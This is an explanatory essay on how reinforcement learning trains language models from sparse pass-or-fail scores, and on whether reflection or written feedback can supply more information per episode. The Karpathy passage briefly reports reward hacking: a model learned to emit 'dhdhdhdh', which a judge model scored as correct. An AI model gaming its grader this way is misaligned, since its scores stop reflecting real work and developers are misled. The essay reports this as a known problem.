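# Learning from Reflection and Written Feedback When Rewards Are Sparse

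## How language models learn from reward, and what a single score leaves out

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it to predict enormous amounts of human writing, then improve it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes the successful attempts more likely in future. The model usually receives one score at the end of each attempt, often just pass or fail. A long attempt contains much more to learn from, so researchers have looked for ways to teach models from more detailed feedback, such as error messages, reviewers' comments, or the model's own account of what went wrong. Most of these methods respond to a criticism of ordinary training, so this section explains how that training works.

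### From prediction to reward

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write, it draws one according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. In pre-training, a procedure called gradient descent works through trillions of tokens of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable.

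Next-token prediction teaches a model to imitate text, and a model can learn a lot this way. But it can still write something that looks just like a proof and isn't one, and next-token prediction penalises that only indirectly. Reinforcement learning rewards the model based on the result itself. In its now common form, it needs tasks whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with known solutions or code with tests.

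*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model, R1-Zero, in this way. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. A rule compared its final answers to maths problems with the correct ones, and test cases checked its code, but nobody scored the reasoning. Training ran for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, or about 5.3 million attempts. During that time, the model's average first-try accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher formerly at OpenAI and Tesla, wrote in a year-end review that training on checkable rewards had become the "de facto new major stage" of building a language model in 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025).

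### One number for every token

Researchers call one complete attempt, from the start of the task to the scored end, an episode. If the final score is the only thing the model learns from, the training is outcome-only. The method that DeepSeek used, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, goes back to *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Older methods trained a second model, often about as large as the first, to estimate how well an attempt ought to go. GRPO drops that model and compares each attempt with its siblings. The model makes $G$ attempts at the same task, attempt $i$ gets a score $r_i$, and its advantage is

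$$A_i = r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G).$$

Take four attempts that score 1, 0, 0, 0. The average is 0.25, so the success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has an advantage of −0.25. Leaving aside some safeguards on the size of the step, training then moves the weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\sum_i A_i \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t}),$$

where $x$ is the task, $y_{i,t}$ is token number $t$ of attempt $i$, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives that token after the ones before it. The inner sum is there because the probability of a whole attempt is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. The advantage sits outside that sum. Every token of the successful attempt gets a push upwards of 0.75 and every token of a failed one gets a push downwards of 0.25, whatever part it played.

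(The original GRPO also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. In the example that is 0.43, and the advantages become 1.73 and −0.58. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argued against this, because it gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. They also removed a division by length, which had made long wrong answers cheaper per token than short ones. Either way the number is the same for every token within an attempt.)

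This may not matter much for a short maths answer, so consider a longer task. A coding agent, meaning a language model that can edit files and run commands, has two hours to move a New York shop's order records into a new accounting system and report the sales for each month. At its third step, the agent assumes the timestamps in the old records are in UTC, the international standard time, when they are already in New York time. It converts them, which moves every order back by four or five hours and puts sales from the first hours of each month in the month before. The rest of the work is sound. At the end, a checking program compares the monthly totals with the right ones and returns "fail".

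Suppose three attempts go that way, and in a fourth the agent happens to compare one order with its receipt, notices the clash and passes. GRPO lowers the probability of everything the agent did in the three failures, including the competent import code. It raises the probability of everything the agent did in the success, including twenty minutes of work on a software library it later dropped.

The method still learns from these four attempts. Their advantages add up to zero, so if all four open with exactly the same step, the one push of 0.75 upwards and the three of 0.25 downwards cancel. Only the differences between the success and the failures affect what the model learns. The receipt check is one of these differences, but so are the abandoned library and every accident of wording and order. Over many groups, the accidents should average out while the receipt check keeps its credit.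 The estimate is therefore right on average but very noisy in any one case. More attempts would reduce the noise, but each one takes two hours here.

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps of an episode caused its result. Zhang (2026) explains in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers, that the problem gets harder as episodes get longer. An easy maths answer runs to about 500 tokens and a hard competition problem to about 23,000, while agents in one software-engineering set-up averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per episode. Zhang judges that giving every token the same advantage is crude but workable in the short cases. In the long ones, a bad tool call at turn 3 and the dozens of correct actions after it all get the same penalty, as happened with the shop's import code.

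This was still a problem in October 2026, when *Self-Credit* proposed a remedy. The paper describes a whole multi-turn episode as receiving one pass-or-fail reward, with one advantage spread uniformly over its tokens. A month later, *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (Manvi, Hong and Frans, 2026) brought back the second model that GRPO had dropped. This model uses extra information in its context to estimate at each token how the episode is likely to turn out. The paper reports more accurate credit and faster improvement.

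### When every attempt fails

With scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, the average is 0 and so is every advantage, so the weights don't change. They also don't change when all four attempts pass. If the model's pass rate on a task, the share of its attempts that succeed, is $p$, then all $G$ attempts in a group get the same score with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$, as *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) notes. At a pass rate of one in four, groups of four produce no update about 32% of the time. At one in a hundred, even groups of sixteen produce no update 85% of the time. When $p$ is zero, groups of any size produce no update.

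*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this more favorably, as a natural curriculum, because training automatically concentrates on tasks at the edge of the model's ability, where some attempts pass and some fail. This works well if the interesting tasks are at that edge, but it offers no way to reach tasks far beyond it. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared checkpoints from two GRPO runs and found that performance tended to be lower when a larger share of tasks had no successful attempt (a correlation of −0.86). This doesn't establish which caused which, since a weaker model will naturally fail more tasks outright.

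*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) gives better evidence from a small controlled experiment. A model of 1.5 billion parameters had to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to the tip of one of its ten arms, each ten nodes long, a puzzle it never solved. The researchers tried a plain relative of GRPO and three methods meant to help when rewards are sparse, meaning that scores come rarely. Two of these grade the individual steps of a solution, and one encourages variety among the attempts. All four methods finished with a success rate of zero.

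One of the step-by-step grading methods failed because its dense feedback still depended on the successes that were missing. It grades a step by continuing from the points before and after it and comparing how often the continuations succeed. If none succeed, both success rates are zero, and so is the grade. Prakash and Buvanesh then used stronger models to write the continuations for the other step-grading method. These models solved the puzzle 65% and 85% of the time, and about half or more of the grades were no longer zero, but the student still did not learn, and its answers often broke down into repeated characters.

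Mixing in easier puzzles, with five arms of five nodes, did work, without any change to the algorithm. Some other easy puzzles did not help. With only two arms, the model learned to try two branches and give up, and with arms of only two nodes, it learned to look up the answer in the list without searching. These results come from one small model on one artificial task, but the obstacle follows from the arithmetic, and a larger model would face it on a harder task.

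This problem can easily arise in the shop's project. The receipts are in the files during every attempt, but if the agent never checks one, sixteen attempts use thirty-two hours of agent time and leave the weights unchanged.

### Lessons in text and lessons in weights

If somebody does find the mistake, there are two places to keep the lesson. The first is the model's context, the text it can read while it works. A model can use information in its context immediately, with no change to its weights, and researchers call this in-context learning. If the next attempt starts with a note that the timestamps are in New York time, the agent will very likely get the months right, but once the note is removed, the mistake is as likely as it was before.

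The second place is the weights. A change there lasts and applies to every later task without anyone having to supply a note, but it is far less precise. In a 2025 interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared how much data the weights and the context store per token. For one model with 70 billion weights, he put the storage at 0.07 bits of weights per token of training text, against about 320 kilobytes of working data per token in the context, a ratio of some 35 million. These figures measure raw storage and give little indication of how much of it is useful. Karpathy broadly agreed with the comparison. He described knowledge in the weights as a "hazy recollection", like that of a book read a year ago, and the context as working memory.

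He also thought that a step between them was missing. People seem to move some of the day's experience into long-term memory while they sleep, whereas a language model starts each new session with the same weights and an empty context. One way around this is to save the lessons as text. The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's "bearish on reinforcement learning" for LLM training* reports his interest in such "system prompt learning", where the model improves through the contents of its instructions. The other way is to move the lessons into the weights, usually by distillation.

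Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In the form most relevant here, the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. The student therefore gets guidance at each position in the text, whereas reinforcement learning gives it one score for the whole text. But distillation requires a teacher that is better than the student, and *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) points out that such a teacher is often unavailable when the aim is to surpass existing models.

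In distillation, researchers measure how far the student is from the teacher with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p(i) \log \frac{p(i)}{q(i)}$, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ more. It is not symmetric. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.51 when $p$ is a 50–50 split and $q$ is a 90–10 split, but 0.37 when the two are swapped. *DeepSeekMath*'s version of GRPO also uses KL divergence, as a penalty that keeps the model from moving too far from a reference copy of itself.

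### What a reviewer would write

A human engineer whose two-hour project had failed in this way might write a short review: "The old records are in New York time, and I assumed UTC at the third step without checking. The import code is fine and can stay. Comparing one order with its receipt would have caught this in the first ten minutes, and I should do that with data from any system I don't know." The review records a fact about this shop, where the mistake happened, what to keep, and a habit to use on other projects. The checking program's verdict contains at most one bit of information, which is the starting point for the argument that long episodes teach too little for the resources they use.

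Often the computer has already produced part of such a review. In an example from Hübotter and colleagues, a program crashes and the programming environment returns the type of error (a division by zero), the line where it happened, and the input that caused it. Outcome-only training reduces all of this to a score of zero. Rich feedback is the general term for text of this kind, whether it comes from a failed test or a person.

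A review can be wrong. Zhang constructs a simple case in which two worlds produce the same record of what an agent saw, did and scored, though the action helps in one world and harms in the other. Even a careful reader couldn't tell from the record alone which world the agent was in. The engineer, however, can open a receipt and get evidence that wasn't collected during the failed attempt.

Karpathy complained to Patel that reinforcement learning doesn't include this kind of reflection. The model tries a problem hundreds of times, its answers are checked against the correct one, and in the successful attempts "every single token gets upweighted", including the wrong turns. He called this "sucking supervision through a straw". "A human would never do this," he said, because people don't make hundreds of attempts, and a person who has found a solution reviews which parts went well and which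 did not. His point about wrong turns is fair for a single attempt but too harsh for a large number of them, where much of the noise averages out. Karpathy himself described the problem as one of noise. He called reinforcement learning terrible but said that everything before it was much worse.

Karpathy argued that scoring a model's intermediate steps is difficult because somebody has to assign the scores, and the obvious candidate, another language model acting as judge, is too easy to fool. He described a training run in which the scores suddenly became perfect. The solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", a string that the judge rated as certainly correct. One can add that string to the judge's training data as an example of a bad answer, but the new judge will have other flaws. DeepSeek had similarly kept learned judges out of R1-Zero's training because models tend to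 exploit them over long runs.

Karpathy proposed a review stage in which the model would go over what happened in an attempt and write new practice examples that improve it when it trains on them. It would also learn how to do this reviewing well. For the shop, the examples might be a set of small exercises with unlabelled timestamps. But he said that a model asked ten times to think about the same chapter of a book will give answers that look reasonable but are nearly identical, and that a model gets worse if it trains on too much of its own output. Karpathy admitted that he had read only the abstracts of many of the papers then appearing on the idea. He had not yet seen anyone "convincingly show that this is possible", though he added that the large laboratories publish little of what they do.

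## The argument that long episodes teach too little for their cost

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The program that checked the shop's monthly totals gave one such answer after two hours of work. If every lesson arrives at that rate, a model needs a very large number of very expensive attempts to learn long projects. This is the per-episode information argument, and it has four premises:

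1. The model learns only from the final score of an episode.
2. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit.
3. Long tasks need very long episodes, which makes each bit expensive.
4. Broad competence takes many bits.

If all four hold, outcome-only training on long tasks either costs too much or produces skill in only a narrow range of tasks. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, made the fullest case for this in the initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL [reinforcement learning] for Frontier Models* (2025). Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Karpathy, separately worked out how the information in a score depends on the pass rate.

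### Three bits per token, or one per million

Ord compares how much a model can learn from each token it processes. In pre-training, the text supplies the correct next token every time. Picking out one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. A model that has learned how common each token is has about 11 bits left to learn from the answer, and a model that can also use the context has about 3, which is Ord's figure for most of pre-training. As a check, he divided GPT-4's storage by its number of training tokens, using rough figures of $3 \times 10^{13}$ bits (for $10^{12}$ weights) and $10^{13}$ tokens, and again got 3 bits per token.

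For reasoning models, Ord started from DeepSeek-R1, whose first version used about 12,000 tokens on each AIME problem. One score per episode then gives less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. For agents, he used results from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which had let OpenAI's o3 use about 16 million tokens per task. o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person an hour and a half. Ord guessed that such an attempt produces about a million tokens of output, so one score gives less than 1 bit per million tokens. A million tokens could therefore teach a model about 3 million bits in pre-training, under 100 bits in reasoning episodes and under 1 bit in agent tasks.

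The figure of a million tokens per episode is a guess, but the conclusion depends little on it. With the 131,000 tokens per episode that Zhang gives for one software-engineering set-up, pre-training would still offer some 400,000 times as much information per token. The comparison also leaves out that writing an attempt uses hardware less efficiently than training on existing text, because a model must write one token at a time, while hardware can process all the tokens of an existing text in parallel.

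Ord quotes the software engineer Steve Newman on what this would mean for a project that lasts a month: "One bit of learning per month is a slow way to make progress."

### What the pass rate does to a score

One bit is the most that a pass-or-fail score can carry, and it carries that much only when the model passes half the time. Patel compared two ways of learning from a question that the model answers correctly with probability $p$. If training shows the model the right answer, the model learns

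$$-\log_2 p$$

bits, which is a measure of how surprising the answer was. If training reveals only whether the model's own answer passed, the model learns on average at most

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

| Pass rate | Bits from the right answer | Bits from a pass-or-fail score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 3.32 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.08 |
| 0.00001 | 16.61 | 0.0002 |

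At a pass rate of 0.01, the right answer carries about 80 times as much information as the score, which provides 0.08 bits per attempt on average. The one attempt in a hundred that passes provides the same 6.64 bits as the right answer, while each of the 99 failures provides about 0.014 bits.

(The top row looks odd, because anyone who has the right answer can work out the score, so the answer can't really be worth less. The two formulas measure slightly different things. The first is the surprise at one particular answer, and the second is an average over both verdicts. At low pass rates this makes little difference to the comparison.)

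Patel then assumed, based on how pre-training improves, that each tenfold rise in the pass rate takes roughly the same amount of compute. A model that starts at 1 in 100,000 needs nearly five such rises to reach 1 in 2, and the score provides almost no information until the last of them. Ord notes a similar problem at high pass rates. Many practical uses need success rates above 99%, but a model that already passes 99% of the time learns 0.08 bits per attempt, the same as one that passes 1% of the time.

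The comparison makes labelled answers look better than they are, because it leaves out the work of producing them. Nobody already has a record of a perfect migration for this shop. If the developers have to find one by running the agent a hundred times, getting the 6.64 bits takes a hundred episodes, and labelled answers lose their advantage over scores.

### Finer scores and shorter episodes

Premise 2 is true of a pass-or-fail score, but developers could instead give marks for partial success. Ord notes that a score stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits of information, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits.

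For example, suppose the shop's checking program reports each of the year's twelve monthly totals separately. The time-zone mistake moves orders across the boundary of nearly every month, so an attempt will usually get almost all the totals right or almost all of them wrong. The twelve verdicts together then give little more than one bit of information, out of a possible twelve. Finer scores help most when the parts of a task fail independently, as the separate features of a program might.

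Repeated attempts can overlap in the same way. If a model gives sixteen different answers to one maths question, at most one of them is right, so the sixteen scores can form only seventeen patterns and carry at most 4.1 bits in total about which answer is correct.

Premise 3 is also slightly too strong. The lengths quoted for AI tasks are usually human working times, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. A project that takes a person a month need not be a month-long episode for an agent. But METR also restricts its long tasks to work that doesn't split into independent pieces, such as debugging a complex system where each fix reveals the next problem. On such a project, a final score can arrive only after the whole chain of work,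 however fast the agent is. Each bit may take less agent time to obtain than Newman's remark suggests, but that time still increases as the work gets longer.

Training might not need the longest tasks if skills learned on shorter ones carry over. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, called this "horizon generalization" in a September 2026 discussion, Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, and counted it among the reasons reinforcement learning had kept improving models. The carry-over would have to be strong for training on tasks that take an afternoon to improve performance on tasks that take a month.

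### A few bits aimed at the task

All these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord notes that a higher limit doesn't guarantee more learning. He points out, though, that for the order to reverse, models would have to learn less than one bit from every million tokens they read in pre-training. He also allows that bits differ in value, since whether an attempt succeeded nearly always matters to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board rarely matters.

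Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, based a full reply on this difference in July 2026. He had at first agreed with Ord's reasoning, and the success of reinforcement learning puzzled him. Reinforcement learning often takes a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred or a few thousand training steps, faster than anything in pre-training, and sometimes produces strong gains after only ten.

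Millidge's explanation is that most of the bits in pre-training go toward predicting words that have little to do with whether anybody completes a task. A pass-or-fail score contains very little information, but all of it concerns success. As evidence, he cites training a model by next-token prediction on its own successful attempts. Every token then provides a signal, so this method supplies far more bits per token than reinforcement learning, yet he writes that it works less well in practice. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the model wrote those attempts itself and the only new information in them is which ones passed, which the pass-or-fail score already provides.

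Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) provide a better comparison in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They froze a model of about 7 billion weights and trained only 13 adjustable numbers, which together take up 208 bits. With GRPO, the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, rose from 76% to 91%. When they trained the same 13 numbers to imitate written solutions, it reached only 83%. Imitation needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well. Their explanation, which resembles Millidge's, is that imitation has to store both the useful and the incidental features of a solution because nothing distinguishes them, whereas GRPO, over many attempts, keeps strengthening only the features that go with success.

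So a noticeable improvement can fit into 208 bits. Some of that improvement may have little to do with maths, since the paper also lists the same untrained model at 88.2% on the same test under a different set-up. The results on harder tests are more convincing. In a run on competition-style problems, training 13 numbers raised the average over six tests from 40.3% to 50.1%, and training all 7.6 billion weights raised it to 55.2%. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training mainly changed its style, for instance by making it write longer solutions. They tested only maths, and Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models.

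The GSM8K run also shows that the upper limit on the information supplied by scores can be far higher than the amount a model learns. The run used 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each and three passes through the set, which makes 90,000 scores. Those scores supplied at most 90,000 bits, of which the model retained at most 208.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* used the information argument to predict that LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, would have ample room for what a model learns in training. LoRA trains a small add-on to a model instead of the model itself. A training run on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts each provides at most 320,000 bits, and the smallest LoRA for a model of 8 billion weights has about 3 million adjustable numbers. In the experiments, LoRA did as well as full training. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025) found a small gap,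 with standard LoRA scoring 42.5% and full training 44.9%. It also reported that some methods with far fewer adjustable numbers did badly, which makes it unwise to rely on the figure of 13.

By the same count, as Thinking Machines note, all 5.3 million attempts in the training of DeepSeek's R1-Zero provided at most 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes. At Ord's rate of 3 bits per token, pre-training would provide as much in 1.8 million tokens, or roughly fifteen novels. Nobody would expect fifteen more novels to produce R1-Zero's gains on the AIME, so a count that treats all bits alike is a poor measure of learning. The same problem arises in choosing among finished models. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, picking one of eight training runs by its test result adds at most three bits, and notes that so little information can go with a large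 difference in score.

Millidge concedes, however, that reinforcement learning still has very few bits to work with, so it succeeds when the model is already close to the behaviour it needs, and it could not teach a model language from nothing. Developers therefore put more and more work into "mid-training", a stage of next-token prediction on material that resembles the target tasks. According to 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese report of Millidge's discussion with O'Neill, Millidge said that mid-training with synthetic reasoning data already brings a model 80% of the way to the final result. Much of what reinforcement learning appears to achieve with a few well-aimed bits therefore depends on the many ordinary bits the model has already learned from next-token prediction.

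His reply also works best when attempts take little compute, because the noise in GRPO's updates averages out only over many groups of attempts. Well-targeted bits are more valuable, but the compute needed to get each one still rises with the length of the episode.

### The record by late 2026

Ord expected the shortage of bits to limit models' breadth more than their depth. He recalled that DeepMind's early game-playing systems became far better than people at single games, while training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. Pre-training had produced abilities that even the developers didn't know about until the public tried the models. He thought such surprises would become rarer with more reinforcement learning, and that progress on chosen benchmarks would imply less improvement on other tasks.

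His companion paper, *How well does reinforcement learning scale?*, used benchmark results from OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate that matching the gain from 100 times more computing at the time of use takes 10,000 times more computing in reinforcement learning. He concluded that further increases on this scale would soon be impractical. The information argument explains this only in part, because needing a million times more computing for every bit would not make later gains harder to achieve than earlier ones. Longer episodes could explain why later gains are harder. If episodes lengthen in proportion to the number already completed, 10,000 times more computing allows only 100 times as many episodes.

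In *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, Epoch AI answered that there is little data on this and that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's o1 and o3. It added that more reinforcement learning can let models solve tasks that no amount of inference compute would have solved before.

Models have kept improving at long tasks. When Ord wrote, the length of tasks they could complete was doubling about every seven months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. A working week is more than twenty-five times the hour and a half that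 o3 managed, though METR has since changed its set of tasks and mostly estimates how long the new ones take people. In a separate evaluation, METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results.

Better pre-training also accounts for some of the recent progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models, measured after pre-training and before any later training. The figures give each model's average surprise per token on text from OpenAI's own codebase, where surprise is the same $-\log p$ as in Patel's formula. Since early 2026 this average has been falling about seven times faster than it did from 2022 through 2025. Better pre-training also helps reinforcement learning, because a stronger model passes more often at the start and then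 learns more from each score.

Ord's expectation has held up better on breadth. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's researchers asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving here too. Faisal notes that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on the design task, while every model had been clearly below it a year earlier.

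Results on ordinary office work are similar. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with extrapolations from METR's chart. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives the internal figures as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and about 9 minutes for Google.

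Ord predicted this unevenness, but something other than a shortage of bits could also produce it. Companies train most heavily on tasks whose results a program can check. Millidge, who rejects the plain bit count, also expects narrow improvement, because the rewards cover a narrow set of tasks. The two explanations imply different remedies. If developers added checkable tasks from many more fields and models quickly became good at all of them, the narrow range of rewarded tasks would have been the problem. If each field instead needed its own enormous training run, premise 4 would look right. The late-2026 results don't distinguish between these cases, and real work is also messier than benchmarks and depends more on background knowledge.

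The record rules out a strong form of the argument, in which one bit per episode would already have stopped progress at tasks of a few hours. It leaves open whether outcome-only training can extend to month-long projects at an affordable price, because published results rarely show how much of a model's skill came from each kind of training.

### What would make the argument obsolete

The responses based on finer scores, shorter episodes and well-aimed bits all leave in place premise 1, that the final score is the only thing the model learns from. Patel suggested that people differ most from models in this respect. An entrepreneur who starts a second company has learned a great deal from the first, but very little of it from whether the company succeeded or failed. She learned more by watching customers, reading contracts and seeing which of her plans failed.

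Premise 1 does not hold for methods that learn from reflection or rich feedback. If training can use an error message, a reviewer's comment or the model's own account of a failure, an episode can teach more than the one bit its score can carry. The argument as stated then fails, but its conclusion could still be true. A long written review may contain mistakes, or nothing the model didn't already know, and training may fail to turn a good review into lasting skill.

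The argument would be obsolete only if a method could learn from long episodes, including tasks that the model almost always fails, and clearly beat outcome-only training with the same total amount of computing, including the computing used to write and process the feedback. The model would have to improve on problems it had not trained on, without a reviewer's notes, and on kinds of work it had not practised. A method that did all this only on short maths problems would show that ordinary training wastes information, but it would not refute the argument, which is about long projects.

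## How much a review of one attempt can add

The engineer's review of the failed migration contained much more information than the checking program's one-word verdict. Some came from what the agent observed during the attempt, such as the files it read and the output of its commands. Some came from what the reviewer already knew, for instance that New York is four or five hours behind UTC. The reviewer also thought further and drew a conclusion that nobody had drawn during the work. An evaluator may add feedback after an attempt too, from one word to a page of comments.

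Only the observations and the evaluator can provide new information about this particular shop. The model's prior knowledge and thinking affect how much it can learn from that information.

### Thinking brings no new evidence

A theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, puts a limit on what thinking can do. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, state it in one line. For any function $t$,

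$$I(t(X);Y) \leq I(X;Y),$$

where $I(X;Y)$, the mutual information, is the number of bits by which seeing $X$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$. In the shop's case, let $W$ be the time zone of the old records, $R$ the full record of the attempt, $S$ the score, and $Z$ the reflection that the model writes after reading both. Then

$$I(Z;W) \leq I(R,S;W).$$

The reflection can't contain more information about the time zone than the record and the score do. This is still true if the model writes ten reflections and compares them. Randomness in the writing doesn't add information either, because the random draws are unrelated to the shop.

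(Strictly, every term here should be conditional on what the model knew before it started. A model that has read about thousands of accounting systems might write that old shop software usually stores local time, though nothing in the record mentions it. A stranger would learn something from that sentence, but the model wouldn't.)

If the record fits two explanations equally well, more reflection may increase confidence but won't provide better grounds for choosing between them. That requires a new observation, for example from opening a receipt.

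The inequality still leaves a lot of room. The information in the record and the score together splits into two parts:

$$I(R,S;W) = I(S;W) + I(R;W \mid S).$$

The one-bit ceiling applies only to the first part. The second part is the information the record adds once the score is known, which can be large in an episode of 131,000 tokens. GRPO uses little of this information from any single attempt, because the scores alone determine whether it makes the attempt more or less likely, and how strongly. A reflection can therefore be useful without creating new information, as long as it uses evidence that outcome-only training doesn't use.

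### Evidence that is hard to use

Suppose the shop takes orders online day and night, and the agent printed all the timestamps during its failed attempt. The fewest orders are stamped between three and five in the morning. That makes sense if the timestamps are in New York time, because customers are asleep, but if they are in UTC, the shop is quietest at around eleven at night, which would be odd. A stronger clue is that the quiet hours stay the same all year. In UTC, they would shift by an hour when New York moves its clocks forward in March and back in November. The record therefore contained evidence against the agent's assumption, but somebody had to count the orders by hour and compare the seasons to see it.

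Ordinary mutual information makes no distinction between the raw timestamps and the finished count, because anyone could compute one from the other. Xu, Zhao and colleagues proposed a measure that does. It starts from a set $\mathcal{V}$ of prediction methods that a given learner is able to use. The learner's remaining uncertainty is the lowest average surprise that any of these methods achieves,

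$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](y)\right],$$

and the usable information is the amount by which $X$ lowers it:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ includes every possible method, this quantity is the ordinary mutual information. If $\mathcal{V}$ is limited, processing the data can increase it. For example, an encrypted message contains as much information as the plain text by the ordinary measure, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. For a reader without that power, the message is almost useless until it is decrypted.

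Xu, Zhao and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024), which uses the same measure to test datasets, describes it as making existing information more usable without creating any new information. The mathematics is the same, but the second description fits reflection better. Counting the orders by hour, like decryption, makes information that is already there easier to use, but it can't reveal what is on a receipt that nobody opened.

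*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) goes further in crediting computation. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games without studying any human games, started with only the rules and a training algorithm, and became a large network that plays better than any person. Because the rules and algorithm both have short descriptions, classical measures imply that it learned almost nothing. The paper proposes a different measure, epiplexity, which is the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing can extract from data, excluding whatever remains random to that learner. A file of random passwords has a lot of ordinary information but almost no epiplexity. One can roughly estimate epiplexity by training a model on the data and measuring the area between the curve of its prediction error and the level where the error settles. Computation can increase epiplexity,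 which is one reason training on text written by a model can help. Finzi and colleagues add that epiplexity doesn't measure whether the extracted structure is relevant to a given task.

Thinking is especially useful for AlphaZero because the rules of a board game determine the answer to every question about the game. Mathematical proofs are similar. But the time zone of the shop's records depends on a choice a programmer made years ago, and thinking can't reveal that choice unless the data contains some trace of it. Most long projects involve both kinds of question.

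### One fatal step in 1,024

In a hypothetical episode of 1,024 steps, exactly one step caused the failure, and each is initially equally likely to be the one. Identifying it takes $\log_2 1024 = 10$ bits of information. An error message that names the step provides all 10 bits, while the verdict "fail" provides none of them, because the attempt would have failed whichever step was to blame.

An agent that gets no such message can still find the faulty step by experiment if it can redo any steps it chooses in a slower but safe way and repeat the rest exactly as before. It first redoes steps 1 to 512 safely. If that run passes, the fault was among them, and if it fails, the fault is in the other half. The agent then splits the remaining 512 steps in the same way, and after ten runs in total, one step is left. Each result gives one full bit of information because pass and fail are equally likely.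 If the agent instead redid a single step per run, the first result would give about 0.011 bits, and the search would take about 512 runs on average.

So pass-or-fail scores can locate the fault in only ten runs, provided the agent chooses its experiments well and remembers the results. Ordinary GRPO does neither, because its attempts at a task differ by chance and each starts without any record of the others. Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2023) argue more generally in *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* that an agent that has to learn from little data must decide what information to seek, how to seek it and what to retain. A reflection that can't identify the mistake can still help by proposing an experiment that would.

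If each of the ten runs takes two hours, the search still takes twenty hours, while reading the message takes a few seconds. The search is much faster if the agent has saved its files along the way and can tell a sound state from a damaged one, because then it only has to inspect the files saved after step 512, then those from the middle of whichever half contains the mistake, and so on. Programmers routinely search this way for the change that broke a program.

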